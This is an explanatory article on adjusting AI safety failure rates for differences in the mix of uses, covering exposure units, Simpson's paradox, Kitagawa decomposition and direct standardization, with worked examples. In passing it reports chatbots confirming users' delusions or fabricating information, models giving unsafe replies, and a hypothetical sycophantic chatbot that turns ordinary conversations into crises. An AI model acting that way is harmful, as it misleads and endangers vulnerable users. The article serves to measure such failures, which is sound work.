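# Adjusting AI safety measurements for differences in users and uses

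## Rates, exposure and the mix of uses

AI developers usually report the safety of a system as a failure rate, such as the share of replies that break the developer's content rules. This rate depends on the users as well as the system. A chatbot has more chances to encourage a delusion when people confide in it about their troubles than when they use it for programming, so the same model can show a higher rate in one product than in another. Demographers faced the same problem when they compared death rates, because a country with many old people has a high death rate even if its doctors are excellent. They developed methods to adjust a rate for the make-up of the population, and these methods also apply to AI systems, within limits.

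### Exposure and its units

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have happened. For vehicles, the natural measure of exposure is distance. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides incidents with self-driving cars by the autonomous miles that companies report to the California Department of Motor Vehicles. No agency collects comparable data for deepfakes, so the paper substitutes the number of stars that programmers had given to eight open-source repositories on GitHub, discounted with age.

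For chatbots, the rate of a problem depends on whether exposure is counted in messages, conversations or weekly users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among about 0.07% of the users active in a week and in 0.01% of messages. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The user figures are higher because someone who sends a hundred messages in a week, one of them worrying, counts as one affected user, but only 1% of their messages are affected. OpenAI's figures on suicide (0.15% of users, 0.05% of messages) are harder to compare because the user figure covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal ideation.

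A rate per user is easily mistaken for a rate per conversation. heise's *ChatGPT*, a news report on the announcement, misreported the 0.15% of weekly users as 0.15% of weekly conversations, then multiplied it by 800 million users to get 1.2 million conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* did the same multiplication and correctly called the result 1.2 million people. Nobody can work out from the published percentage how many conversations those people had.

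It would be a worse mistake to read a similar figure from Anthropic as agreement with OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week of December 2025. It found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of them, a rating given when the AI confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied fabricated information.

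The similarity between OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.076% is a coincidence, since the first is a share of weekly users and the second is a share of conversations. Converting one into the other requires knowing how many conversations each user has and how the severe ones are distributed among users. Suppose the average Claude user had ten conversations that week. If every severe conversation belonged to a different person, 0.76% of users had one. If each affected person had ten severe conversations, only 0.076% of users were affected. The published rate is consistent with both cases. The two figures also count different events. OpenAI looked for signs of illness in what users wrote, while Sharma and colleagues looked for what the AI might do to a user's beliefs. OpenAI's figure would therefore stay at 0.07% even if the chatbot answered every psychotic user perfectly.

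### The mix of uses

Even with one unit and one definition, an overall rate averages over uses whose rates differ considerably. Sharma and colleagues sorted the conversations by subject and computed how often those in each subject showed moderate or severe potential for any of three harms, namely distorted beliefs, moral judgments handed over to the AI, and personal decisions handed over to it. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. Software development made up about 40% of all use, which pulled the overall rate down.

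A stratum is a group of conversations, users or tasks that we treat as alike for the purpose of a comparison. The mix is the share of all use that falls in each stratum. The crude rate is all failures divided by all use, with no adjustment for the mix. If every conversation belongs to exactly one stratum, then

crude rate = sum over strata of (share of use × rate in the stratum).

If *N* is total use, *n* is the use in a stratum and *k* is the number of failures there, the stratum contributes *k*/*N* to the crude rate. This equals (*n*/*N*) × (*k*/*n*), the stratum's share of use times its failure rate. The crude rate is the sum of these products across all strata. This follows from arithmetic and needs no assumption. The rest of adjustment is deciding which shares and rates to put into that sum.

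Take an invented product with 100,000 conversations a week.

| Use | Share of use | Failure rate | Share × rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 60% | 0.1% | 0.06% | 60 |
| Work and study | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% | 150 |
| Personal advice | 10% | 8% | 0.80% | 800 |
| All | 100% | | 1.01% | 1,010 |

A tenth of the use produces four fifths of the failures. Now let personal advice grow to 20% of conversations and programming shrink to 50%, with the model unchanged. The crude rate becomes 0.05% + 0.15% + 1.60% = 1.80%. Anyone watching only the crude rate would conclude that the product had become much more dangerous, although it treats each kind of request exactly as before. (More people are coming to harm, of course, and for some purposes that is the fact that matters.)

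Real data seldom fit the formula neatly. The chart that Anthropic published with the Claude study puts software development at about 40% of conversations, education and career at 38%, and business and finance at 26%. These three shares alone add up to more than 100%, so a conversation can evidently belong to several subjects. Multiplying each subject's share by its rate and adding the results therefore won't give the crude rate, because that calculation requires categories that do not overlap.

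The identity helps explain a trend in the same study. In conversations users submitted as feedback, moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic lists several possible causes, including a changing user base and changes in who sends feedback and what they send it about. It also suggests that better models draw fewer complaints about incompetence, which would leave troubling conversations as a larger share of the feedback. Each of these changes in the mix could raise the rate even if the model's behaviour within each stratum stayed the same. The researchers could not distinguish between the explanations, and they do not attribute the rise to any particular model.

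### Why test suites do not give traffic rates

A test suite also has a mix of uses, which its designers choose. They have good reason to fill it with hard cases. If a failure occurs once in ten thousand ordinary replies, a test of a thousand ordinary prompts will most likely miss it. OpenAI chose the examples in its mental-health tests because they were highly likely to elicit bad answers, and it states that the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Its updated GPT-5 model complied with the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, but this does not mean that 9% of ChatGPT conversations on those subjects were going wrong.

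A model's rate of unsafe answers can be much higher on a test set than in actual use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for OpenAI's models. The test set, Challenging Prompts, consists of real user prompts that had led a model to misbehave before. GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 5.4% of the prompts on sexual content. In actual use, graders found disallowed sexual content in 69.4 of every 100,000 model replies, or 0.0694%, which is lower by a factor of 78.

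One might hope to use 78 as an exchange rate between tests and traffic. The other categories for the same model rule that out.

| Category (GPT-5) | Unsafe on difficult prompts | Unsafe per 100,000 production turns | First rate ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 1.8% | 35.2 | 51 |
| Sexual content | 5.4% | 69.4 | 78 |
| Self-harm | 5.1% | 5.6 | 911 |
| Violence | 9.1% | 7.7 | 1,182 |

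Self-harm and sexual content look about equally troublesome on the test, but in traffic one is twelve times as common as the other. Much of this difference comes from the denominators. The 5.4% is a share of difficult prompts about sex, while the 69.4 is a share of all replies, the great majority of which concern everyday topics such as recipes and homework. A category that users rarely bring up will have a low traffic rate however badly the model handles it.

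The traffic figure, 69.4 per 100,000, comes from conversations of people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, software that calls the model directly, temporary chats, and conversations with attached files. Anyone applying a rate should first state which use it is meant to apply to, called the target population. For this figure, the target population is a large part of consumer ChatGPT use, and the rate may not hold for other uses.

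In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of passes and failures. They recommend combining these proportions with estimates of how often the tested situation occurs in real use. They calculate that systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in implied risk once these estimates are included.

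### Three reasons why two rates differ

Two rates that use the same unit may still differ because the systems respond differently to the same request, because the mix of requests differs, or because the people counting failures found a larger share of them in one case than in the other.

Detection errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose harm occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and an automatic detector catches 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. In a million conversations, it flags 90 harmful and about 1,000 harmless ones, so the measured rate is 0.109%, eleven times the true rate. A detector that catches the same share of harmful conversations with a tenth of the false alarms gives 0.019% for the same traffic. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. The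 Claude study could instead undercount harm at its first step, where a screening classifier discards conversations that look irrelevant. In validation, this screen kept almost 90% of the conversations containing moderate or severe cases, so roughly a tenth never reached the main classifier.

Public incident counts also depend on somebody noticing a failure and reporting it. Abraham and colleagues point out that such counts combine the frequency of harm per unit of exposure, the scale of deployment and the propensity to report. In *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, one independent research site supplies the largest block of records, and vendors with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) uses databases that depend on media coverage, and links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered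 with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. That ranking reflects how many people use ChatGPT, how closely journalists follow OpenAI and whatever is wrong with its models, and the count alone cannot show how much each contributes. Counts can also rise while the rate falls. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that AI usage is growing substantially faster than incidents, though its incident index combines actual harms, thwarted misuse and lawsuits, and its authors consider it very noisy.

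Adjustment corrects only for the mix of uses. It changes the weight each stratum has in the overall rate but leaves the stratum rates as measured. If a company's detector misses half of the failures in every stratum, its stratum rates and its adjusted rate will all be half of what they should be. A difference that remains after adjustment may come from the system or from how failures were counted, and other evidence is needed to tell which.

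### Two tasks and one assumption

Adjustment has two uses in AI safety, projection and comparison. An evaluator uses projection to estimate the failure rate in real traffic from test results. She keeps the failure rate measured for each stratum in the tests and weights it by that stratum's share of the target population. She uses comparison to find out which of two or more products fails more often on the same work. Because the recorded failures come from products with different mixes of uses, she has to remove the effect of those differences.

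Both tasks assume that rates within a stratum carry over. For projection, this means that the model fails as often on the test prompts in a stratum as it would on the real requests there. The sexual-content figures show how large the error can be if this assumption is false. Suppose that "sexual content" is a stratum and that all failures of this type fall inside it. If the 5.4% failure rate from the difficult prompts held throughout the stratum, a traffic rate of 69.4 failures per 100,000 turns would imply that 1.3% of all turns belong to it. But if 10% of turns belonged to it, the true failure rate inside it would be 0.7%. An evaluator who multiplied the correct share by the test rate would then forecast 540 failures per 100,000 turns, nearly eight times the actual number. The test rate would be too high because prompts that earlier models had already failed on are harder than ordinary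 requests on the same topic.

Comparing two products by reweighting their strata assumes that each stratum contains similar users in both products. But the medical questions might come from nurses checking doses in one product and from frightened patients at home in the other. Reweighting can't correct for this difference because it lies within a stratum. Splitting the stratum by type of user would help, provided that both companies record who is asking and that each part still has enough failures to estimate a rate.

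## How pooled rates can reverse a comparison

A product can fail less often than its rival in every kind of conversation and still have a higher crude failure rate. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in a 1951 paper. The reversal can happen because the two crude rates average over different mixes of uses.

### An invented example

X and Y are imaginary chatbots. People use both for everyday requests, for personal advice and in crises, but in different proportions. All the figures are invented.

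| Use | X: share of use | X: failures per 100,000 | Y: share of use | Y: failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 70% | 10 | 90% | 12 |
| Advice | 20% | 100 | 9% | 120 |
| Crisis | 10% | 1,000 | 1% | 1,200 |
| All (crude rate) | 100% | 127 | 100% | 33.6 |

Y fails 20% more often than X in every stratum. But X's crude rate is 127 (7 from everyday use, 20 from advice and 100 from crises), while Y's is only 33.6 (10.8 from everyday use, 10.8 from advice and 12 from crises). Y therefore looks almost four times safer, and a buyer who relied on the crude rates would choose the worse product for every purpose.

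A reversal like this requires the mix to differ between the products and the risk to differ between the strata. If Y had X's mix, its crude rate would be 152.4 and it would correctly look worse than X. Direct standardization corrects for the difference in mix by applying both products' rates to one shared mix. If every stratum had the same risk, the mix would not matter, because an average of equal numbers is the same whatever the weights. Even when both conditions hold, the comparison reverses only if the difference in mix outweighs the difference in quality.

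Because risk is so concentrated here, a small difference in mix is enough to reverse the comparison. If X had the same 9% share of advice conversations as Y, its crude rate would equal Y's once crises made up about 1.6% of X's conversations, compared with 1% of Y's. Extra everyday use could also reverse the order. If X handled 100,000 conversations a week and gained 900,000 everyday ones, its crude rate would fall to 21.7, below Y's.

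Comparisons have reversed in real data too. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, reproduce a calculation that the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard published in 1882. Westergaard counted 341 deaths among Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870. At the death rates of Danish men of the same ages, he would have expected 301, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. When he used separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392 and doctors looked healthier than their neighbours. The expected number rose because the doctors had spent four fifths of their years at risk in Copenhagen and the towns, where men died younger.

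The doctors do not fit the strict paradox, because 74 of them died in the countryside, where local rates implied 53 deaths. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) separates the strict form from several looser ones, including cases where the combined result merely differs from the average across the groups. If one AI product is better than another in every stratum, it will come out ahead under any mix applied to both, but if each is better in some strata, the winner can depend on the mix.

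### Splitting the gap into mix and rates

X's crude rate exceeds Y's by 93.4. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method in 1955 that splits such a gap into a part due to the mix and a part due to the rates. For each stratum,

mix part = (X's share − Y's share) × average of the two rates,

rate part = (X's rate − Y's rate) × average of the two shares.

When the brackets are multiplied out, the two parts add up to X's share times X's rate minus Y's share times Y's rate, because the other terms cancel. Summing the parts over the strata gives the whole gap.

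| Use | Difference in share | Average rate | Mix part | Difference in rate | Average share | Rate part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | −20 points | 11 | −2.2 | −2 | 80% | −1.6 |
| Advice | +11 points | 110 | +12.1 | −20 | 14.5% | −2.9 |
| Crisis | +9 points | 1,100 | +99.0 | −200 | 5.5% | −11.0 |
| All | | | +108.9 | | | −15.5 |

If both products failed at the average of their two rates for each use, X's mix of uses would put its pooled rate 108.9 above Y's. If both had the average mix, X's lower failure rates would put its pooled rate 15.5 below Y's. Together, these effects give the actual gap of 93.4. The totals are easier to interpret than the individual rows of the mix column, because a product can only have a larger share of one use by having a smaller share of another.

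The results depend on the choice to use averages. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) describes a version for death rates that first changes the age composition, holding the rates constant, and then changes the rates at the new composition. Going from Y to X in that order gives +118.8 for the mix and −25.4 for the rates. Changing the rates first gives +99 for the mix and −5.6 for the rates. Kitagawa's figures are the averages of the results from the two orders.

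Labour economists use the method to study wages and jobs. *Decomposing Wage Stagnation* (2026) uses the averages, while *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) mainly uses a three-part version. This version measures the changes in mix and rates from a fixed baseline and separately reports the interaction that arises when both change together. With Y as the baseline, the parts are +118.8 for mix, −5.6 for rates and −19.8 for the interaction. Dividing the interaction equally between the other two gives Kitagawa's result. In every version, the mix raises X's crude rate and X's better performance lowers it, but the size of the second effect ranges from 5.6 to 25.4. Anyone who publishes such a split should therefore say which version they used.

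### Coding agents and the tasks they are given

Pooling rates could reverse a comparison of AI coding agents, since developers give them different kinds of work. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,156 pull requests by five agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, which the project's maintainers can merge or reject. The researchers started with 33,596 requests to projects with at least 100 stars on GitHub. They kept requests that were closed, were made to projects with permissive licences, and had been reviewed or commented on by somebody other than the creator. They counted a request as accepted if the maintainers merged it.

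| Agent | Pull requests | Accepted, whole period | Accepted, 19 May to 30 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 2,002 | 77.9% | 79.9% |
| Cursor | 569 | 74.5% | 74.4% |
| Claude Code | 139 | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,194 | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Devin | 2,252 | 61.6% | 68.0% |

Both conditions for a reversal held, since the agents had different mixes of tasks and acceptance varied by task. Bug fixes made up 41.6% of requests for Copilot, 22.3% for Claude Code, and between 25% and 28% for each of the other three agents. New features made up 52.5% for Claude Code, 29.2% for Copilot, and between 29% and 42% for the other three. Acceptance ranged from 55.4% for performance improvements to 84.0% for routine chores.

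Comparing the agents within each type of task nevertheless left their order largely unchanged. On bug fixes, Codex had a rate of 83.0%, ahead of Cursor at 80.4% and Devin at 45.6%. Pinna and colleagues ran 64 tests, each comparing two agents on one type of task, and 6 remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. In all 6, the agent that did better on the task also had the higher overall rate.

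A few individual results went the other way. Maintainers accepted 64.7% of Devin's requests involving software tests and 59.6% of Codex's, but that difference was not significant. Claude Code had the highest acceptance rates for new features (72.6%) and documentation (92.3%). The documentation rate is based on about 13 requests, so one more rejection would have lowered it to roughly 85%. Cursor had the highest rate for software tests, 77.8%, but on fewer than 20 requests. These results do not establish that any ranking reversed.

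The mix had little effect because the agents differed most in their shares of features and fixes, which maintainers accepted at almost the same average rate (66.1% and 66.0%). Documentation had a much higher rate, 82.1%, but its share ranged only from 8.6% to 16.9%. If an agent's documentation share rose from the bottom of that range to the top, replacing features, its overall rate would rise by a little over one percentage point, while Codex led Devin by 16 points.

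The period of observation mattered more for Devin. Its data cover 32 active weeks, while Copilot's cover 11. Devin's acceptance rate rose from about 60% to about 80% over those 32 weeks. When Pinna and colleagues compared all five agents over the same 11 weeks, Devin's rate rose to match Copilot's. Stratifying only by task would not have shown this.

The study measures how often maintainers merge agents' code, so it doesn't measure harm. Maintainers can merge code with security flaws, and they may check documentation less strictly than features. The tests also treat pull requests to the same project as independent, although one lenient project could account for many of an agent's merged requests.

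### Leaderboards that change with the questions

When every model answers the same benchmark questions, the mix of questions is the same for all of them, so the strict paradox cannot occur. The ranking can still depend on which questions the designers chose. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted questions from 54 benchmarks by subject and compared 15 open-weight models. Of the 105 pairs of models, 31 (29.5%) ranked in one order on science questions and in the opposite order on questions about art and sports.

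The researchers then drew sets of 1,000 questions in four ways, two of which matched the subject mix of an existing evaluation. A model's accuracy varied by an average of 3.4 percentage points across the four methods in English and 5.0 in Korean. For a hypothetical legal chatbot, choosing questions to suit the job changed which model ranked first.

Language may matter even more than subject. On the public website Arena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models in 116 languages. The paper ranked the models using all the votes and separately using groups of votes. The overall top five models moved by an average of 5 to 14 places in the rankings for individual language families. Grok-4, third overall, came last among Afro-Asiatic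 languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hausa. Rankings by task alone stayed close to the overall ranking.

Some of that movement is probably noise. Moondra and colleagues fitted a ranking to any group with at least 50 votes, but with 50 votes between pairs of models, each of the 52 models appears only about twice. They also judged each group's ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, which makes rankings based on few votes look more accurate than they are. A slight change in preferences can also move a model many places, because the models' scores are so close. On Arena's own leaderboard, the first model would beat the fiftieth in only 53% of votes. The votes also record which answer people liked, and that may have little to do with which answer was safe.

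### A loss hidden by a larger gain

An overall score can also hide a harm when the mix hardly changes. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three language models to show less gender bias and then tested them for other biases using BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Half of the questions lack the information needed to answer them, so the correct choice is "unknown" or similar, and a model that picks a person is guessing. The other half supply that information.

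Mistral 7B's overall accuracy on questions about physical appearance rose from 68.66% to 75.11%. Its accuracy rose from 47.33% to 72.46% on the questions that supplied the information needed to answer them, but fell from 88.77% to 77.75% on the ambiguous ones, which means that it judged people without evidence more often. The other two models also improved overall on appearance questions, while their accuracy on the ambiguous ones fell by 14.3 and 2.4 percentage points.

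Paraschou and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, but the strict form would require accuracy to fall on both kinds of question while the total rose. Here accuracy fell on ambiguous questions but rose by more on the others. Ambiguous questions accounted for 51% of Mistral's usable answers before training and 50% after, so the mix barely changed. But the benchmark's designers chose the equal split, and real users may ask the two kinds in other proportions. If more than about 70% of their questions were ambiguous, the same two changes in accuracy would produce an overall loss.

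### Which figure answers the question

For X and Y, the crude and stratified rates are both correct, but they are useful for different decisions. A company planning how many staff it needs to follow up harmful conversations would use the crude rate, because X will produce almost four times as many of these conversations per 100,000 as Y. Someone choosing a chatbot for a particular purpose would use the rate in that stratum.

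A regulator asking which product is more dangerous also needs to know why the mixes differ. Suppose a health service refers distressed patients to X. X then has more crises because of who its users are, and comparing the products within each stratum is fair. But if X's tendency to agree with everything turns ordinary conversations about bad moods into crises, X has caused part of the difference in mix, and comparing only within strata would leave out that harm. The table of shares and rates could be identical in both cases, so the regulator can't determine from the table alone which comparison to use.

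## Direct standardization to one shared mix of uses

Direct standardization calculates the failure rate each product would have if all the products handled the same mix of uses and each kept its own failure rate within each stratum. An analyst first chooses the shared mix, which gives every stratum a share of use. She then estimates each product's failure rate in each stratum, multiplies it by the stratum's share, and adds up the results for each product.

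The invented chatbots X and Y had crude rates of 127 and 33.6 failures per 100,000 conversations, although Y failed more often in every type of use. Averaging their two mixes gives a shared mix of 80% everyday use, 14.5% advice and 5.5% crises. With this mix, X's standardized rate is 8 + 14.5 + 55 = 77.5, and Y's is 9.6 + 17.4 + 66 = 93.0. Y's standardized rate is 20% higher than X's, as is its rate in every stratum. The gap of 15.5 equals the rate part in Kitagawa's method.

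The figures 77.5 and 93.0 are useful only for comparing products under the same mix of uses. Neither is the failure rate of any traffic that X or Y actually had.

### Thinly tested strata

If the analyst checks *n* conversations in a stratum and finds a failure rate of *r*, the variance of the standardized rate is

variance = sum over strata of share² × *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*.

The formula uses each stratum's share in the shared mix and assumes that the conversations are independent. The standard error is the square root of the variance. A stratum with a small *n* can dominate the sum, because the shared mix may give it much more weight than it has in the product's own traffic.

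Suppose Y's developer checks a million conversations from its own traffic, of which 10,000 are crises. The standard error of Y's standardized rate is then 6.3 per 100,000, and crises contribute 91% of the variance. Checking another 900,000 everyday conversations would barely change the standard error, but checking another 10,000 crises would lower it to 4.6. A million conversations from X would include ten times as many crises, so X's standard error would be 2.2. With a million conversations from each product, the gap of 15.5 has a standard error of 6.7 and is probably not due to chance. With 100,000 from each, the standard error would be 21, and we could not tell which product is better.

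An evaluator who chooses how many cases to test in each stratum can get a smaller standard error. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) gives the classical rule for a fixed budget, which goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman. The number of tests in a stratum should be proportional to its share times the standard deviation of the outcome within it, divided by the square root of the cost per test. If all tests cost the same, about 44% of Y's tests should be everyday conversations, 25% advice and 30% crises. A million conversations chosen this way would give a standard error of 2.0 instead of 6.3. The evaluator needs a rough idea of the failure rates beforehand, which a small pilot can supply.

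### How the mix can decide the winner

If Y's failure rate in crises were 800 per 100,000 instead of 1,200, Y would fail less often than X in crises but more often in every other use. Which of the two had the lower standardized rate would then depend on the shared mix.

| Shared mix (everyday / advice / crisis) | Source of the mix | X | Y | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 9 / 1% | Y's traffic | 28.0 | 29.6 | X |
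| 88 / 10.1 / 1.9% | Pooled traffic, if Y has nine times as much as X | 37.9 | 37.9 | Tie |
| 80 / 14.5 / 5.5% | Pooled traffic, if both have the same amount | 77.5 | 71.0 | Y |
| 70 / 20 / 10% | X's traffic | 127 | 112.4 | Y |

If advice stays at 9% of the mix, Y ranks first once crises exceed about 1.8%. The rows describe different populations, so no statistical test can determine which row is right.

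A product that does better in every stratum avoids this problem, but only if the measure is a weighted average of stratum rates. Developers often judge failure detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success. A pooled AUROC isn't an average of the stratum figures, because it also compares failures in one stratum with successes in another. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) compares 35 methods of estimating a language model's uncertainty on four tasks. In 66 comparisons, one method had the higher AUROC on every task but the lower pooled AUROC under some mix of the four.

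### Candidates for the shared mix

Pooled traffic is a natural standard for a table of many products. It makes the standardized rate for all products together equal their actual overall rate. But the largest product dominates the mix, and the standard shifts whenever market shares do. In the table above, Y could gain or lose first place because of how many people use it.

A developer who wants to know whether a rival's model would serve the developer's own users better can use its own product's traffic as the standard. That product's standardized rate is then the same as its crude rate. The choice of standard can change the size of the measured difference, as it does in comparisons of death rates in New Zealand. The Māori population is much younger than the rest of the country, so its crude death rate in 1996–2000 was 0.64 times the non-Māori rate, even though Māori had higher death rates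 in every age group. Robson, Purdie and colleagues (2007), in *Age standardisation*, recalculated the ratio with three standards. It was 2.24 with the Māori age structure, 2.10 with a "world" population devised in the 1950s, and 2.02 with a newer one from the World Health Organization. The World Health Organization standard gives the most weight to old people, among whom Māori and non-Māori death rates differed least.

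All three standards reverse the crude comparison, so the choice of standard here changes the size of the disparity but not its direction. That choice could still affect policy. External causes of death ranked third among Māori under the Māori standard but fifth under the other two. Robson and colleagues report that in the United States, replacing the 1940 standard population with the 2000 one cut the ratio of Black to White death rates for 1995 from 1.6 to 1.4, using the same deaths.

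A fixed, published standard lets readers compare results across years and publications until someone revises it. In 2013, the European Union's statistical office replaced its 1976 standard population with one that has a larger share of older people. Tadayon, Wickramasinghe and Townsend (2019) found in *Examining trends in cardiovascular disease mortality across Europe* that the change roughly doubled standardized death rates from cardiovascular disease. Most countries kept similar ranks, but the rate for men in Kazakhstan moved from 34th lowest of 51 to 28th lowest. *Time to update the Japanese standard population for comparing mortality rates* recommends also examining the rates for each age group, because a standardized rate can hide opposite trends in the young and the old.

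For AI, a public collection of real conversations could supply a fixed mix. Yu and colleagues suggest something close to this, multiplying the share of harmful test prompts that a model fails to refuse by how common such prompts are in WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot use. Two of the four results in their worked example do not follow from this formula. Multiplying their inputs for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku gives about 900 unrefused requests per 100,000 queries for sexual content, 150 for violence and extremism, 7 for hate and 1 for self-harm. The model refused more than 80% of the test prompts in each category, and most of the difference between categories comes from how often people make each kind of request. A developer whose users differ from WildChat's could use these weights to compare models, but the weights would poorly predict the rate of unrefused requests in its own traffic.

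Buyers can standardize to the mix of uses they expect to have. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, built an interface that lets people choose and weight types of prompt from the voting site Arena and see how the ranking of models changes. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming, so the site's overall ranking gives programmers' needs a lot of weight. By contrast, classification and information extraction make up about 63% of requests to the internal platform of the company in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which built its own test from roughly 100,000 monthly queries. A buyer who can't run such a test needs vendors to publish the rate for each stratum, because nobody can reweight a single standardized figure.

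### A benchmark under three mixes

The choice of mix matters less if all plausible mixes produce the same ranking. Hait checked this on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, using published results for 15 language models. He fixed three mixes in advance. The first weighted all subjects equally, the second weighted them by their number of questions, and the third doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects, which raised their combined share from 40% to 57.5%.

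Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 79.7%, 79.6% and 77.6% under the three mixes, but the ranking of the 15 models stayed the same. No mix of these subjects could have changed the order of the top two, because Llama-3-70B-Instruct beat Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct in all 57 subjects, by 0.3 to 31.6 percentage points.

Hait describes the three mixes as deliberately similar, so the result is weak evidence about larger shifts in use. The mixes in general-purpose tests can differ much more. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* found that humanities and social science made up 25.5% of Arena's questions but more than half of MMLU's. The MMLU scores also measure correct answers, and models that rank in the same order across exam subjects may not do so across kinds of harm.

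Choosing the mix in advance can save a lot of testing. Hait simulated repeated comparisons of the top two models, drawing questions until a confidence interval showed which was better. When he drew questions in proportion to the chosen mix and kept a single interval, the median comparison took 305 questions under each of the three mixes. When he kept a separate interval for every subject, which lets an analyst apply any other mix later, the median was 24,000 to 30,400 questions. He notes that this second method is intentionally conservative for a single overall comparison and that sharper methods exist.

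### Hospitals with empty categories

Direct standardization requires a rate for every product in every stratum of the shared mix. If the strata are narrow, some products will have no cases in some of them. Twenty topics, thirty languages and four age groups already make 2,400 strata. Hospital statisticians have the same difficulty when they adjust for patients' diagnoses, ages and other illnesses. Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013), in *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, preferred the direct method in theory but called it "practically impossible" with many predictors.

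Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell (2013), in *Direct risk standardisation*, found a way round this problem. They studied about 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals in 2007/8, using a model with more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics. Every hospital had no patients in some combinations, and the combinations it did have often carried less than 80% of the total weight.

Leaving out the empty categories can reverse a comparison. In an example by Nicholl and colleagues, one hospital has death rates of 20% for children, 10% for adults and 20% for the elderly. A second hospital admits no children, and its death rates for adults and the elderly are 20% higher than the first's, at 12% and 24%. If the standard population is 25% children, 50% adults and 25% elderly, the first hospital's standardized rate is 15% and the second's is 12%, because the missing children count as zero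 deaths. Rescaling the second hospital's remaining weights to add up to 100% raises its rate to 16%. This restores the right order, but the second hospital now looks 7% worse instead of 20%, and the two hospitals have different weights.

To solve this, the researchers grouped patients by risk. A young emergency patient and an older patient admitted for planned surgery may have the same chance of dying, and a hospital that treats few of one may treat many of the other. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which predicts a probability from several characteristics, to the patients of all the hospitals together and used it to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 30 days of admission. They then divided the patients into 20 groups by predicted risk, with about the same number of deaths in each, because equal numbers of patients would have left some low-risk groups without any deaths.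 They calculated each hospital's death rate in each group and weighted it by that group's share of all patients.

The new rates differed noticeably from conventional direct rates with rescaled weights. Two of the eight worst hospitals under the conventional method were not among the worst 40 under the new one. The new results were very close to indirect standardization, which compares a hospital's deaths with the number expected if average rates applied to its own patients. In a second dataset, of 18,668 emergency admissions to nine centres, the two methods' figures for each centre differed by at most 0.03, where 1 is the average. Hospital rankings with 10 and 25 groups had a correlation of 0.998, so using more than ten groups made little difference.

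This agreement does not validate the risk model, because both methods used the same model and would share its errors. Nicholl and colleagues think the choice of model probably matters more than the choice of method. They also point out that their hospitals had similar patients, and that indirect figures become less comparable as patients differ more. *Evaluating Risk-Adjusted Hospital Performance Using Large-Scale Data on Mortality Rates of Patients* uses no risk groups. It averages each hospital's predicted death rate over all the patients in the study, as if that hospital had treated them all. For kinds of patients that a hospital never admitted, this figure relies entirely on the model.

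### Grouping AI conversations by risk

*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) applied a similar idea to test questions. The study rewrote prompts in different writing styles, but the rewriting succeeded more often at some difficulty levels than at others, which could leave too many easy questions. To correct for this, the study measured each original prompt's difficulty by the average performance of all its models, so that one model's weakness would not make a question look hard. It then grouped the prompts by difficulty and restored each group's original share.

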